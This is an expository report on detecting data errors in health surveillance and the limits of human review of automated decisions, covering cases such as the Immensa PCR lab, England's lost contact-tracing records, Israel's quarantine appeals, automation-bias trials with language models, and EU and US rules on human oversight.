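A large number of errors can all look plausible. In September and October 2021, staff at a private laboratory in Wolverhampton, England, run by Immensa, set the wrong threshold for how much virus counts as a positive PCR test for COVID-19. The UK government's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* says the laboratory processed about 417,000 tests in that period and wrongly reported roughly 43,000 as negative. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative …* later put the number at around 39,000. Each of these records could be complete, correctly formatted and attached to the right person. "Negative" is also the most common result, so a check on individual records would have found nothing wrong.

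### Comparing two measurements

The Immensa error was discovered because people who had tested positive with a home test then received a negative PCR result. The PCR test was supposed to confirm the home test, so the natural conclusion from a single disagreement was that the home test had been wrong. A cluster of disagreements from one laboratory is much stronger evidence of a laboratory error than a single case.

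The UK Health Security Agency, which took over the testing programme that October, now looks for such clusters routinely. UKHSA (2022) describes daily monitoring of each laboratory and a report that compares the share of positive results across test types and regions. At Immensa, the error lowered the share of positive results by about ten percentage points. A comparison with other laboratories would probably have revealed a gap that large, if they were testing similar people.

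Comparing two measurements misses errors that they share, such as when a thin wall affects two Bluetooth apps in the same way. It can also make a system worse if the software handles disagreements badly. Nizami, McGregor and Green found this when they tried to reduce false oxygen alarms in a Canadian intensive care unit for newborns (*Integrating Physiological Data Artifacts Detection With Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2021).

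A pulse oximeter measures oxygen and pulse rate with the same light, while electrodes on the chest measure heart rate separately. If the two rates differ, the oximeter has probably lost a good signal, so its oxygen reading is suspect. One program therefore ignored oxygen readings whenever the rates differed by more than a set amount. Researchers tested several versions of it on recordings from 11 babies, whose oximeters had sounded 119 alarms.

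| Alarm system | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's oximeter | 85% | 46% |
| Wider limits and a short delay | 80% | 41% |
| The same, with the heart-rate comparison | 82% | 50% |
| The same, with smoothing instead of the comparison | 80% | 39% |

The comparison increased false alarms because the two rates often differed briefly. Each time, the software dropped a few oxygen readings, which broke one long alarm into several short ones. Smoothing, which replaced each reading with the median of the last ten seconds, worked better. Nizami and colleagues suggest that the software could instead keep the previous alarm state while the signal is poor. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study included only 11 babies, one of whom was much sicker than the rest. But the study shows that designers must decide both when a gate should reject a reading and what should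 happen afterward.

### England's lost COVID-19 cases

A completeness count checks whether all the expected records have arrived. In its strongest form, the sending system reports how many records it sent, and the receiving system compares that number with how many it loaded.

England's contact-tracing service would have benefited from such a count in 2020. Between 25 September and 2 October, the records of 15,841 people with positive tests did not reach contact tracers on time. Fetzer and Graeber explain in *Does Contact Tracing Work?* that the records passed through an Excel spreadsheet that had reached its maximum number of rows, and the software cut off the records that did not fit. Officials discovered the loss on 3 October.

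If a laboratory system sends 9,000 cases and the tracing system loads 7,000, comparing the two totals reveals the loss, even if nobody knows which cases are missing. The first total has to come from the laboratory system. If a spreadsheet used to transfer the cases had cut off the missing rows, its row count would match the tracing system's total.

Comparing the day's total with the usual total is a weaker check. The lost records were about 15–20% of all cases in that period, and infections were rising, so the loss could have looked like slower growth. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used this kind of check in BioSense, a national system that monitored visits to hospitals and clinics. Tokars, English and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* that the check could detect only large-scale problems.

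Even an exact count of records won't reveal errors in their contents. For example, if a nurse using Nova's glucose meter files a result under the previous patient, the number of results is still correct.

#### How many infections did the loss cause?

Fetzer and Graeber used the error as a natural experiment because, by chance, some parts of England lost many more cases than others. They compared otherwise similar areas and found that infections and deaths later rose faster where more cases had gone untraced. Their most conservative estimate, given in the *Non-Technical Summary*, is more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths, or about eight extra infections for each delayed case.

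The method works only if the affected areas had no other reason for faster growth. Johns Hopkins' *Does contact tracing work?*, a review of the study, notes that unmeasured differences between areas could have affected the results, although Fetzer and Graeber looked carefully for them.

In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) followed the people involved instead of comparing areas, as earlier work had. They compared 15,285 people whose records went missing with 43,742 who tested positive at about the same time and whose records arrived normally. The median time from test to tracing was six days in the first group and three in the second. The researchers then checked how many of each group's contacts, and of those contacts' own contacts, became infected.

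There was a small effect outside the home. Among the contacts' own non-household contacts, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other group. With household contacts included, the figures were 5.8% and 5.7%. There was no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths, though there were too few deaths to rule out a small difference in mortality.

These differences imply far fewer extra infections than the first study did. Applied to all the non-household contacts the delayed group reported, they amount to about 90 extra infections over two rounds of transmission. Even if each of those led to 30 more, the total would be under 3,000.

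The second study's figure is probably too low, because the study could count only contacts whom people named, and tracers never reached about half of those. It would also miss an event where one person infected dozens of strangers. Several of its researchers worked for UKHSA, which replaced the agency responsible for the error. But they knew exactly which cases had gone missing, whereas the first study treated everyone tested between 20 and 27 September as affected. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review, includes one natural experiment on the tracing failure, apparently the second study. It rates the study as high quality and the result as "not suggestive" of an effect.

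The effect was probably limited, and Findlater and colleagues give good reasons why. The patients still received their own results on time, so they could isolate and warn people themselves. Most of the contacts they named lived with them and had often caught the virus already. Ordinary tracing was also slow, so three more days of delay made less difference than they would have in a fast system.

### Missing values read as normal

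The most dangerous way for software to handle a missing value is to treat it as normal without telling anyone. *Avoiding Data Disasters* (Thomas, 2021) describes a British app in which people with COVID-19 recorded their symptoms. Researchers using it to estimate how many people stayed ill for months assumed that anyone who stopped recording had recovered. They concluded that only 1.5% still had symptoms after three months, while other studies found 10–35%. The app was frustrating to use and left out common long-term symptoms, so many people stopped using it while they were still ill.

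Suppose 1,000 people use an app to record their symptoms. After three months, 15 still report symptoms and 700 have stopped recording. The share of users who are still ill is 1.5% if all 700 have recovered and 71.5% if none have. The data cannot show where the true figure lies within this range. Phoning a random sample of the 700 would narrow it considerably, but nobody would think to do this if the software had already counted them as recovered.

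#### The study of clinical risk scores

*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) applies the same reasoning to individual patients. Emergency doctors use risk scores to decide how urgently someone needs care. The HEART score for chest pain, for example, gives points for factors such as the patient's age and the level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. Language models can now calculate these scores from doctors' notes, but the notes are often incomplete.

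In Vera Zúñiga's system, a language model only reads the note. It marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, and must quote the words that support its answer. Ordinary code rejects any quotation that does not appear in the note and marks that finding as unknown. The code then works out the lowest and highest totals still possible:

$$\text{lowest} = \text{known points}, \qquad \text{highest} = \text{known points} + \text{most points the unknown findings could add}$$

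If a patient has 2 HEART points and nobody has recorded troponin, which can add up to 2 more, the total could be from 2 to 4. That range covers both low and moderate risk, so the system asks the doctor for the troponin result. If the patient had 0 points without troponin, the total could not exceed 2 and the risk would be low whatever the result, so the system would not ask.

Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested this on 1,200 invented patients, 200 for each of six calculators. Each finding had a 30% chance of being missing from the note, and a simulated doctor answered the questions. The table compares the method with three alternatives. The last is a more powerful language model that chose what to ask and when to answer.

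| Method | Correct risk category | Questions per case | Patients placed in too low a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every unknown finding | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Treat unknown findings as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Let the language model decide | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Asking only useful questions halved the doctor's work without reducing accuracy. Treating unknown findings as normal put about one in twelve patients in a category that was too low.

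The ranking changed when the simulated doctor became less reliable, failing to answer 10% of questions and getting 5% wrong. The method that treated unknowns as normal now had the highest accuracy of the four, at 88.0%, compared with 87.0% for the method that asked only useful questions. But it still placed 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.3% for the other method.

The careful method had lower overall accuracy because Vera Zúñiga counted a refusal to decide as a wrong answer. If the doctor could not supply the one result that mattered, the careful method declined to choose a category, while the other assumed the result was normal and often happened to be right. When the careful method did choose, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 90% for the other. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the method that assumes missing results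 are normal, which is the more dangerous of the two.

The language model that decided for itself did worst with the unreliable doctor, at 83.5%, and in 2.7% of cases it answered before it had enough facts to determine the category. However, it read messy notes more accurately, so the study does not show that fixed rules are better in every respect.

The share of patients placed in too low a category also depends on how the test was built. Vera Zúñiga chose the cases so that half of the notes left the category open, and a hospital with fuller notes would see fewer errors. But real notes may not be much fuller. The recorded facts settled the category in only 52% of 584 published case reports, and in only 13% for the HEART score. Treating unknowns as normal gave the right category in 69% of the reports. A language model from the same family as the main reader wrote the invented notes, which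 probably made them easier to read.

#### The limits of refusing to decide

A system that withholds a decision when information is missing protects patients only from gaps it can detect. If a patient's note contains another patient's troponin result, no finding is missing, so the system will calculate a confident and possibly wrong score.

When a system refuses to decide, someone also has to handle the undecided cases. One option is to assume the highest risk still possible. With the unreliable doctor, this placed roughly 10–13% of patients in too high a category. That may be acceptable in an emergency department if almost nobody is missed. It would be much harder to justify in a quarantine system that confined everyone whose location was uncertain.

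### Brazil's data-quality index

In disease surveillance, missing data are often just late. Suppose a town's clinics normally see 100 patients with flu-like illness a week and enter 90 of the records in time for a weekly analysis. In an outbreak, 130 patients come, but the busy staff enter only 70% of the records in time. The software counts 91 records, almost the same as the usual 90, so it doesn't detect the outbreak.

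Brazil has an early-warning system that looks for unusual rises in flu-like illness in the records of public clinics. The government collects these records mainly for funding and asks municipalities to update them only once a month, with four more months for corrections, while the warning system analyses them every week. Florentino, Bertoldo Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Primary Health Care Data Quality on Infectious Disease Surveillance*, added an index that judges whether each municipality's data are good enough to use. It has two parts, both covering the latest eight weeks:

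- **Completeness** is the share of weeks with any clinic visit on record.
- **Timeliness** is the share of records that staff entered within two weeks of the visit.

The team ran the warning software on the data as they arrived and again on the completed data, for all 5,570 municipalities from October 2023 to March 2024. The higher the data quality, the more often the early data produced the same warning in the same week as the completed data.

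| Data | Warnings that agreed |
|---|---|
| All municipalities | 65% |
| Completeness of 100% | 76.7% |
| Completeness of 100% and timeliness of at least 80% | 80.4% |
| Municipalities that met both standards in at least 80% of weeks | 82.3% |

More than a third of the warnings in the completed data were missing from the early data, when health officials could have used them. Requiring both standards reduced this share to about a fifth. The improvement may be slightly smaller in future, because the team measured it on the same data it used to choose the standards.

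The index is a rough measure. A week counts as complete if it contains a single record, so a municipality that lost a fifth of its cases every week, as England did, would still score 100%. Records that have not arrived cannot be counted as late. Florentino and colleagues had no access to individual patients' records, so they could not check whether the diagnoses were right. Agreement with the completed data therefore shows that the early data were sufficient without confirming that the outbreaks were real.

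In a typical week, 29% of municipalities failed the data quality standard. São Paulo, Brazil's largest city, met it in less than 60% of weeks. If officials ignored warnings from places with poor data, they would have no warnings for millions of people and might mistake that absence for good health. A low score is more useful as a reason to call the municipality and ask what is happening.

### How Delphi replaced alerts with rankings

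That kind of follow-up takes staff time, so agencies need a way to decide which problems deserve it. Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes US health data, first tried the usual method of sending an alert whenever a value was too far from what its software expected:

$$\frac{|\text{observed} - \text{expected}|}{\text{standard deviation}} > 3$$

Joshi explains in *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* why Delphi's alerts failed and the group turned them off. If 1% of values trigger an alert, a million values produce 10,000 alerts, which would take 500 hours to check at three minutes each. The group tried a stricter limit, meant to flag one value in 10,000, but many data streams had only a few hundred past values, too few to show what a one-in-10,000 value looks like. Using one rule for all streams missed important events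 in some of them, and adjusting hundreds of rules by hand was tedious.

Its replacement, FlaSH, ranks recent values by how surprising they are, so nobody has to choose a limit in advance. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time or the remaining values look unremarkable.

To score a county's daily case count, FlaSH first corrects for the day of the week, since laboratories report fewer cases at weekends. It predicts the count from the previous seven days and calculates

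$$k = P(D < \text{observed}), \qquad D \sim \text{Binomial}\!\left(N, \frac{\text{predicted}}{N}\right)$$

where N is the county's population. Suppose a county of 100,000 people has a predicted count of 50 and an observed count of 80. If the prediction were right, chance would typically move the count by only about 7, so k is very close to 1.

A high k may still be unremarkable, because predictions are often wrong by more than chance would explain. FlaSH therefore compares k with its past values across all the counties in the state. The final score is |2p − 1|, where p is the position of today's k among those values, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A value in the middle scores 0, and one at either extreme scores close to 1. This lets reviewers compare a small county with a large one.

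Joshi and colleagues tested FlaSH in 2023 against the judgement of 13 experts who worked with the data. The experts looked at 89 unusual values from five streams, and a majority thought 25 of them worth investigating. FlaSH agreed with the majority about 80% of the time, but dismissing every value would have scored 72%. On a measure that gives equal weight to the values worth investigating and the rest, FlaSH scored 73%, compared with 50% for dismissing every value.

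FlaSH was most useful for finding what people overlook. Some values seemed worth investigating to most experts, but many of those experts said they would probably have missed them unaided. FlaSH ranked these values 1.3 on average, near the top of its list. DeepLog, a neural network, ranked them 2.3 on average, but it could not finish training on Delphi's 3,341 streams of case counts within a day. FlaSH took less than three minutes. Delphi has used FlaSH since February 2023.

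By 2025 Delphi had built a review system around the rankings, with maps, filters and graphs of neighbouring regions, that handled up to 5 million values a day. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, followed three reviewers for three months. The reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the previous system and about five times as fast as with a ranked list alone. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before.

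The figure of 54 shows how much a ranking helps people who would otherwise search without one. Joshi and colleagues describe the previous system as alert-based, but reviewers had given up on its alerts and were browsing graphs by hand, often guided by what they had heard on the news. The figure also measures speed, and nobody knows how many important events the reviewers missed. Reviewers did not need to correct any recorded event during the three months, which is mildly encouraging.

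Ranking tends to miss bias that builds up slowly. FlaSH compares each day with the previous week, so a slow bias becomes part of the baseline and never reaches the top of the list.

### Why the data changed

Reviewers can use their knowledge of outside events, which no gate or ranking can calculate from the data. If hospital admissions double overnight, the cause may be an outbreak or a new rule that requires hospitals to count patients they previously left out. The numbers could be identical in both cases. Joshi and colleagues point out that software might take days to adapt to such a change, while a person who has heard about the new rule can explain it immediately.

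BioSense sometimes showed a sudden one-day rise in visits at a single hospital, and analysts linked some of these rises to known incidents through newspaper reports and personal contacts. Tokars and colleagues report that on three occasions the patients did not exist, because hospitals had entered artificial records into their emergency-department systems during preparedness drills. A well-made drill record will pass every automatic check because it is designed to look like a real patient's.

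Once people understand what causes a false alert, they can often automate the solution, but a person is still needed the first time a new problem occurs. Hospitals could mark drill records, for instance, so that the software ignores them. Between 2003 and 2006, BioSense also issued alerts because clinics had entered the code for "plague" instead of "plaque", and the CDC later changed its procedures to prevent this.

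The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort, became the most comprehensive source of US data on the pandemic. It collected its figures from the states, which often changed what they reported and where. Thomas quotes one of the project's engineers, who believed that a fully automated system set up in March 2020 "would have failed within days." The project used software to support manual work, and reviewers repeatedly caught errors in the states' figures.

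People can also check a system's output. *Automated Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Nagraj, Hulme-Lowe and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that automated its weekly forecasts of COVID-19 and flu for US states but kept a human review at the end. The software ran early on Monday morning, and the team had the rest of the day to look at graphs and exclude any state whose forecast seemed implausible. They found this necessary because even a good model sometimes produced an absurd curve, especially when a state had reported its cases irregularly.

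Nagraj and colleagues did not measure whether their review improved the forecasts, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for a plausible forecast. A reviewer might remove a correct forecast because it shows an unexpected surge, the kind of forecast officials most need. The team could test for this by keeping the excluded forecasts and later scoring them against what happened.

#### The cost in staff and time

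Reviewing data takes a lot of work. The COVID Tracking Project relied on 500 volunteers over 15 months. Delphi needs only three reviewers, but only because a core team of six spent 18 months building their tools. A local health department is unlikely to have that many volunteers or a team to build such tools.

The delay matters more for some decisions than for others. A weekly forecast can wait until Monday evening, and an outbreak alert can usually wait for a phone call to the hospital. An automated insulin pump cannot wait, so it has to rely on automatic gates.

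How quickly an organisation finds an error also depends on how it treats the people who notice a problem. In the Immensa case, local health teams were hearing from people with contradictory results, which gave them information the national system lacked. Several national teams looked into the reports, but the government's investigation found that there were gaps in how they worked together and that they took too long to find the cause. Local staff felt that their concerns were not being treated as a priority. During the delay, the laboratory issued about 1,000 false negative results a day.

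## Human review of individual decisions

A person who checks a data stream can correct an error for a whole county at once. Someone who receives a wrong quarantine order needs a person to look at a single case. Governments often present this kind of review as the safeguard that makes automated decisions acceptable, but it works only if four premises hold:

1. The reviewer has evidence that does not come from the faulty sensor.
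2. The reviewer can recognise the error.
3. The reviewer has enough time.
4. The reviewer can change the decision before it does harm.

To stop a wrong dose from an automated insulin pump, a nurse needs a separate blood glucose reading, enough knowledge to see that the dose doesn't fit the reading, time to compare the two, and permission to stop the pump. If any of these is missing, the wrong dose goes ahead. If each were present in 80% of cases, independently of the others, review would stop only 41% (0.8⁴) of wrong doses.

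### Appeals against quarantine in Israel

Israel began its phone tracking in spring 2020 without any right of appeal, according to Privacy International's *Israel*. Thousands of people had to quarantine because of location data they could not challenge. When the tracking resumed on 1 July, people again had no way to appeal at first. Toch reports that the Health Ministry set up an appeal procedure a few days later, and that calls then overwhelmed its hotline.

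Some of the quarantine orders were plainly wrong. Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020) reports that one plaintiff lived in London and could not have been near a patient in Israel. Shindman's *Israel's corona tracking in chaos as healthy people ordered into quarantine* describes a lawyer whose message put him near an infected person between 11 and 12 on a Sunday morning. The lawyer said he had been alone in his office then, and that none of the firm's ten other lawyers had received a message.

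The phone system at Israel's health ministry had crashed, and television crews filmed it disconnecting callers. One man in quarantine got through, but an official told him to expect an answer in four days, by which time his quarantine would be over. The health minister, Yuli Edelstein, apologised for the backlog and promised more staff, Ynet reported.

The ministry could have predicted the workload. About a third of the 70,949 people who received messages in the first week appealed, or roughly 3,400 a day. At ten minutes per appeal, reviewing them would take about 70 people working eight-hour shifts. A proper investigation takes much longer. *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (State Comptroller of Israel, 2021) reports that the fastest group of contact tracers completed an average of 6.4 interviews each per day. At that pace, the appeals would have required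 about 530 people.

Delays in answering appeals matter because people who were wrongly quarantined stay confined while they wait. If an order arrives five days after the supposed contact, nine of the 14 days remain, and a four-day wait for an answer takes up almost half of them. Later in July, Israel's parliament required the ministry to answer appeals within 24 hours, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset passes law authorizing Shin Bet tracking of virus carriers until January*.

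Even a prompt reviewer had little evidence to work with. *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021) explains that the GSS gave the ministry its findings but no raw data and no access to its tracking system. The independent evidence came mostly from the people who appealed. They knew where they had been, but they also had a reason to deny a contact, and an official on the phone could not easily tell whether an account was honest. The GSS responded to appeals that the ministry forwarded, but rechecking the same location data could repeat the original error.

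### Why the share of successful appeals is not an error rate

According to Toch, the ministry granted about 60% of appeals in the first weeks. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Studies to Break the Chain of Transmission* reports 62% for 1 July to 26 August 2020. The ministry rejected about 13% and closed the rest without deciding them, so about 83% of the appeals it decided succeeded.

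Some newspapers treated these figures as a measure of the tracking system's accuracy. *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) gave the 62% as evidence of "false positives". The Times of Israel reported that about 60% of all those told to quarantine in early July were released on appeal. That is hard to reconcile with the first week's figures, since only about a third of recipients appealed.

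People who appeal are not a random sample of those who receive orders. The table shows two imaginary systems that each send 1,000 orders. The first makes far fewer mistakes, but both have the same appeal figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 200 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong orders | 150 | 250 |
| Appeals against correct orders | 150 | 50 |
| Successful appeals against wrong orders | 135 | 175 |
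| Successful appeals against correct orders | 45 | 5 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 60% | 60% |
| True share of wrong orders | 20% | 50% |

The outcome of an appeal does not prove whether the original decision was wrong. Overloaded staff may accept any plausible account, or reject someone who cannot prove where they were. The Comptroller's 62% figure also covers objections to quarantine orders in general, including orders issued after an interview with a patient.

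The totals for July are a little more informative. Israel National News reported that phone tracking had sent 246,000 people into quarantine that month, while Ynet put the number at 224,000. Nearly 50,000 people obtained early release. If all of them had been quarantined because of phone tracking, they would make up 20–22% of the people it sent into quarantine. For the reasons above, this is only a rough guide to the share of wrong orders.

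Appeals were still worthwhile because they gave tens of thousands of people their freedom back. The Comptroller told the ministry to find out why so many objections were justified.

### Automation bias

Doctors and officials who routinely check a system's output may accept it despite evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. Unlike people who appeal a decision, they don't start out suspecting a mistake.

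*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the normal recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

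The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered reasoning scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably never saw the errors.

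The trial showed that even trained doctors do worse with wrong AI advice than with correct AI advice. It had no group without AI, so it does not show how doctors given wrong advice compare with doctors given none.

Warnings can help physicians review AI recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

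The interval is wide, so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable, and the trial could not separate the effects of the two warnings. The traffic light also depends on the three other models not sharing ChatGPT's mistake. If a faulty sensor gave all four models the same wrong reading, the light might well be green.

Experience seems to protect people from AI errors better than a short course does. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises their results, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the explanations help laypeople on average only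 if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

Experienced physicians kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But even the physicians deferred more if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. A reviewer whose screen opens with the system's decision is therefore more likely to defer to it.

#### Earlier experiments

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used. A deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

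The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have exposed the biased model. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with them, and the improvement over having no explanations was small enough to be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise finds across the research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

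*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
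|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group, but still followed many of them. The physicians in Xu's study did better, perhaps because the tasks were different.

None of these experiments took place in routine care, and their systems were wrong far more often than most useful products. It is unclear which way these differences distort the results. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, but doctors may take more care with real patients than with written cases. The experiments also tested clinicians, who can check an AI's output against their own medical knowledge. An official reviewing a quarantine order has no independent knowledge of where the person has been, and *Cognitive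 reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

### Alarm fatigue

Reviewers also miss errors because they see too many alerts. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care at one US hospital over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

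If about eight in nine rhythm alarms are false, a nurse who rushes to every one will usually find nothing wrong. Slowing down is a fairly reasonable response, but it delays help for the patient who needs it. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. On the ordinary ward, 99% of alarms required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. Some of the delay may have other causes, since a nurse with many alarms may also have sicker patients.

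Written alerts have a similar effect. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Repeated reminders, which rarely contained anything new, lowered acceptance further.

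Human review can fail when a system produces many false positives, so the agency has to reduce them before a reviewer can catch the rest. Suppose an officer has eight hours to check 480 quarantine orders. She has one minute for each, which is too little for a phone call. If better sensors or a stricter threshold cut the number to 48, she has ten minutes for each.

One way to review a decision is to ask the person concerned before raising the alarm. In *Project Hermes*, Chakraborty (2026) tested a program that asks the wearer of a fitness tracker a few questions when the tracker's data suggest an approaching migraine. Over 60 days, the questions cut one participant's false alarms from 29 to two. The participant had to give about 150 answers, or 2.5 a day, which could become tiresome. This is only a demonstration on one person, and the paper's percentages are inconsistent. But the wearer knows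 things the tracker cannot measure, such as whether she has just been running.

### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

Review can also make decisions worse, because people sometimes override a system that is right. Suppose a system makes an error in a share e of its decisions. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors but wrongly changes a share f of the correct decisions. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

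$$e \times c > (1-e) \times f$$

A reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct decisions reduces the total number of errors only if the system is wrong often enough. If it is wrong 20% of the time, she removes 100 errors and adds 24 for every 1,000 decisions. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she removes 25 and adds about 29, so her review slightly increases the total even though she is just as careful.

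Some medical AI may already be accurate enough for this to matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the results for the 50 participants. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it evidently made little use of its ability.

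Doctors may have learned to work better with AI since then. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a much larger gap. Microsoft's system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. With a gap this wide, letting generalists overturn the system's diagnoses whenever they disagreed would probably add errors.

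But simulated cases of this kind usually assume that the test results are correct. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes an earlier version of Microsoft's experiment, in which a second language model stood in for the hospital. It answered questions from the published case and, where the case gave no result for a test, made up one that fitted. Such a simulation contains no swapped blood samples or drifting sensors. The 2026 scores are strong evidence of how well the system reasons from sound information, but they probably don't show how well it copes with faulty inputs.

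Better reasoning may help an automated system detect some faulty inputs, such as a glucose reading that contradicts the rest of the record, but not a plausible reading that belongs to another patient. A nurse at the bedside may notice that the patient looks well, or that the name on the wristband doesn't match the record. She can catch this error even if she is worse than the system at diagnosis, because she has evidence it lacks.

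This suggests giving reviewers a narrower task. They help most by checking the inputs and considering circumstances the system cannot observe, rather than by repeating its calculation, which adds least. An agency can also limit review to the cases where it is most likely to help, such as those near a threshold or with missing data.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. A quarantine order that software sent without anyone examining the case would be a clear example.

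The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes the decision necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law has to set the safeguards, which need not include an appeal to a person. Decisions based on health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A government could therefore legalise automatic quarantine orders in an emergency.

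An agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every output without reading it. Europe's data protection authorities have said since 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score that health officials nearly always follow.

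Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires those who design high-risk AI systems to ensure that people can oversee the systems effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

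None of this is binding yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products. The list does not name contact tracing. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, which might exclude a formula like the Swiss app's.

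In the United States, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the FDA regulates software at all. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a health professional's decision is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026 to be more permissive. For example, if only one option is medically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules merely because the software recommends only that option.

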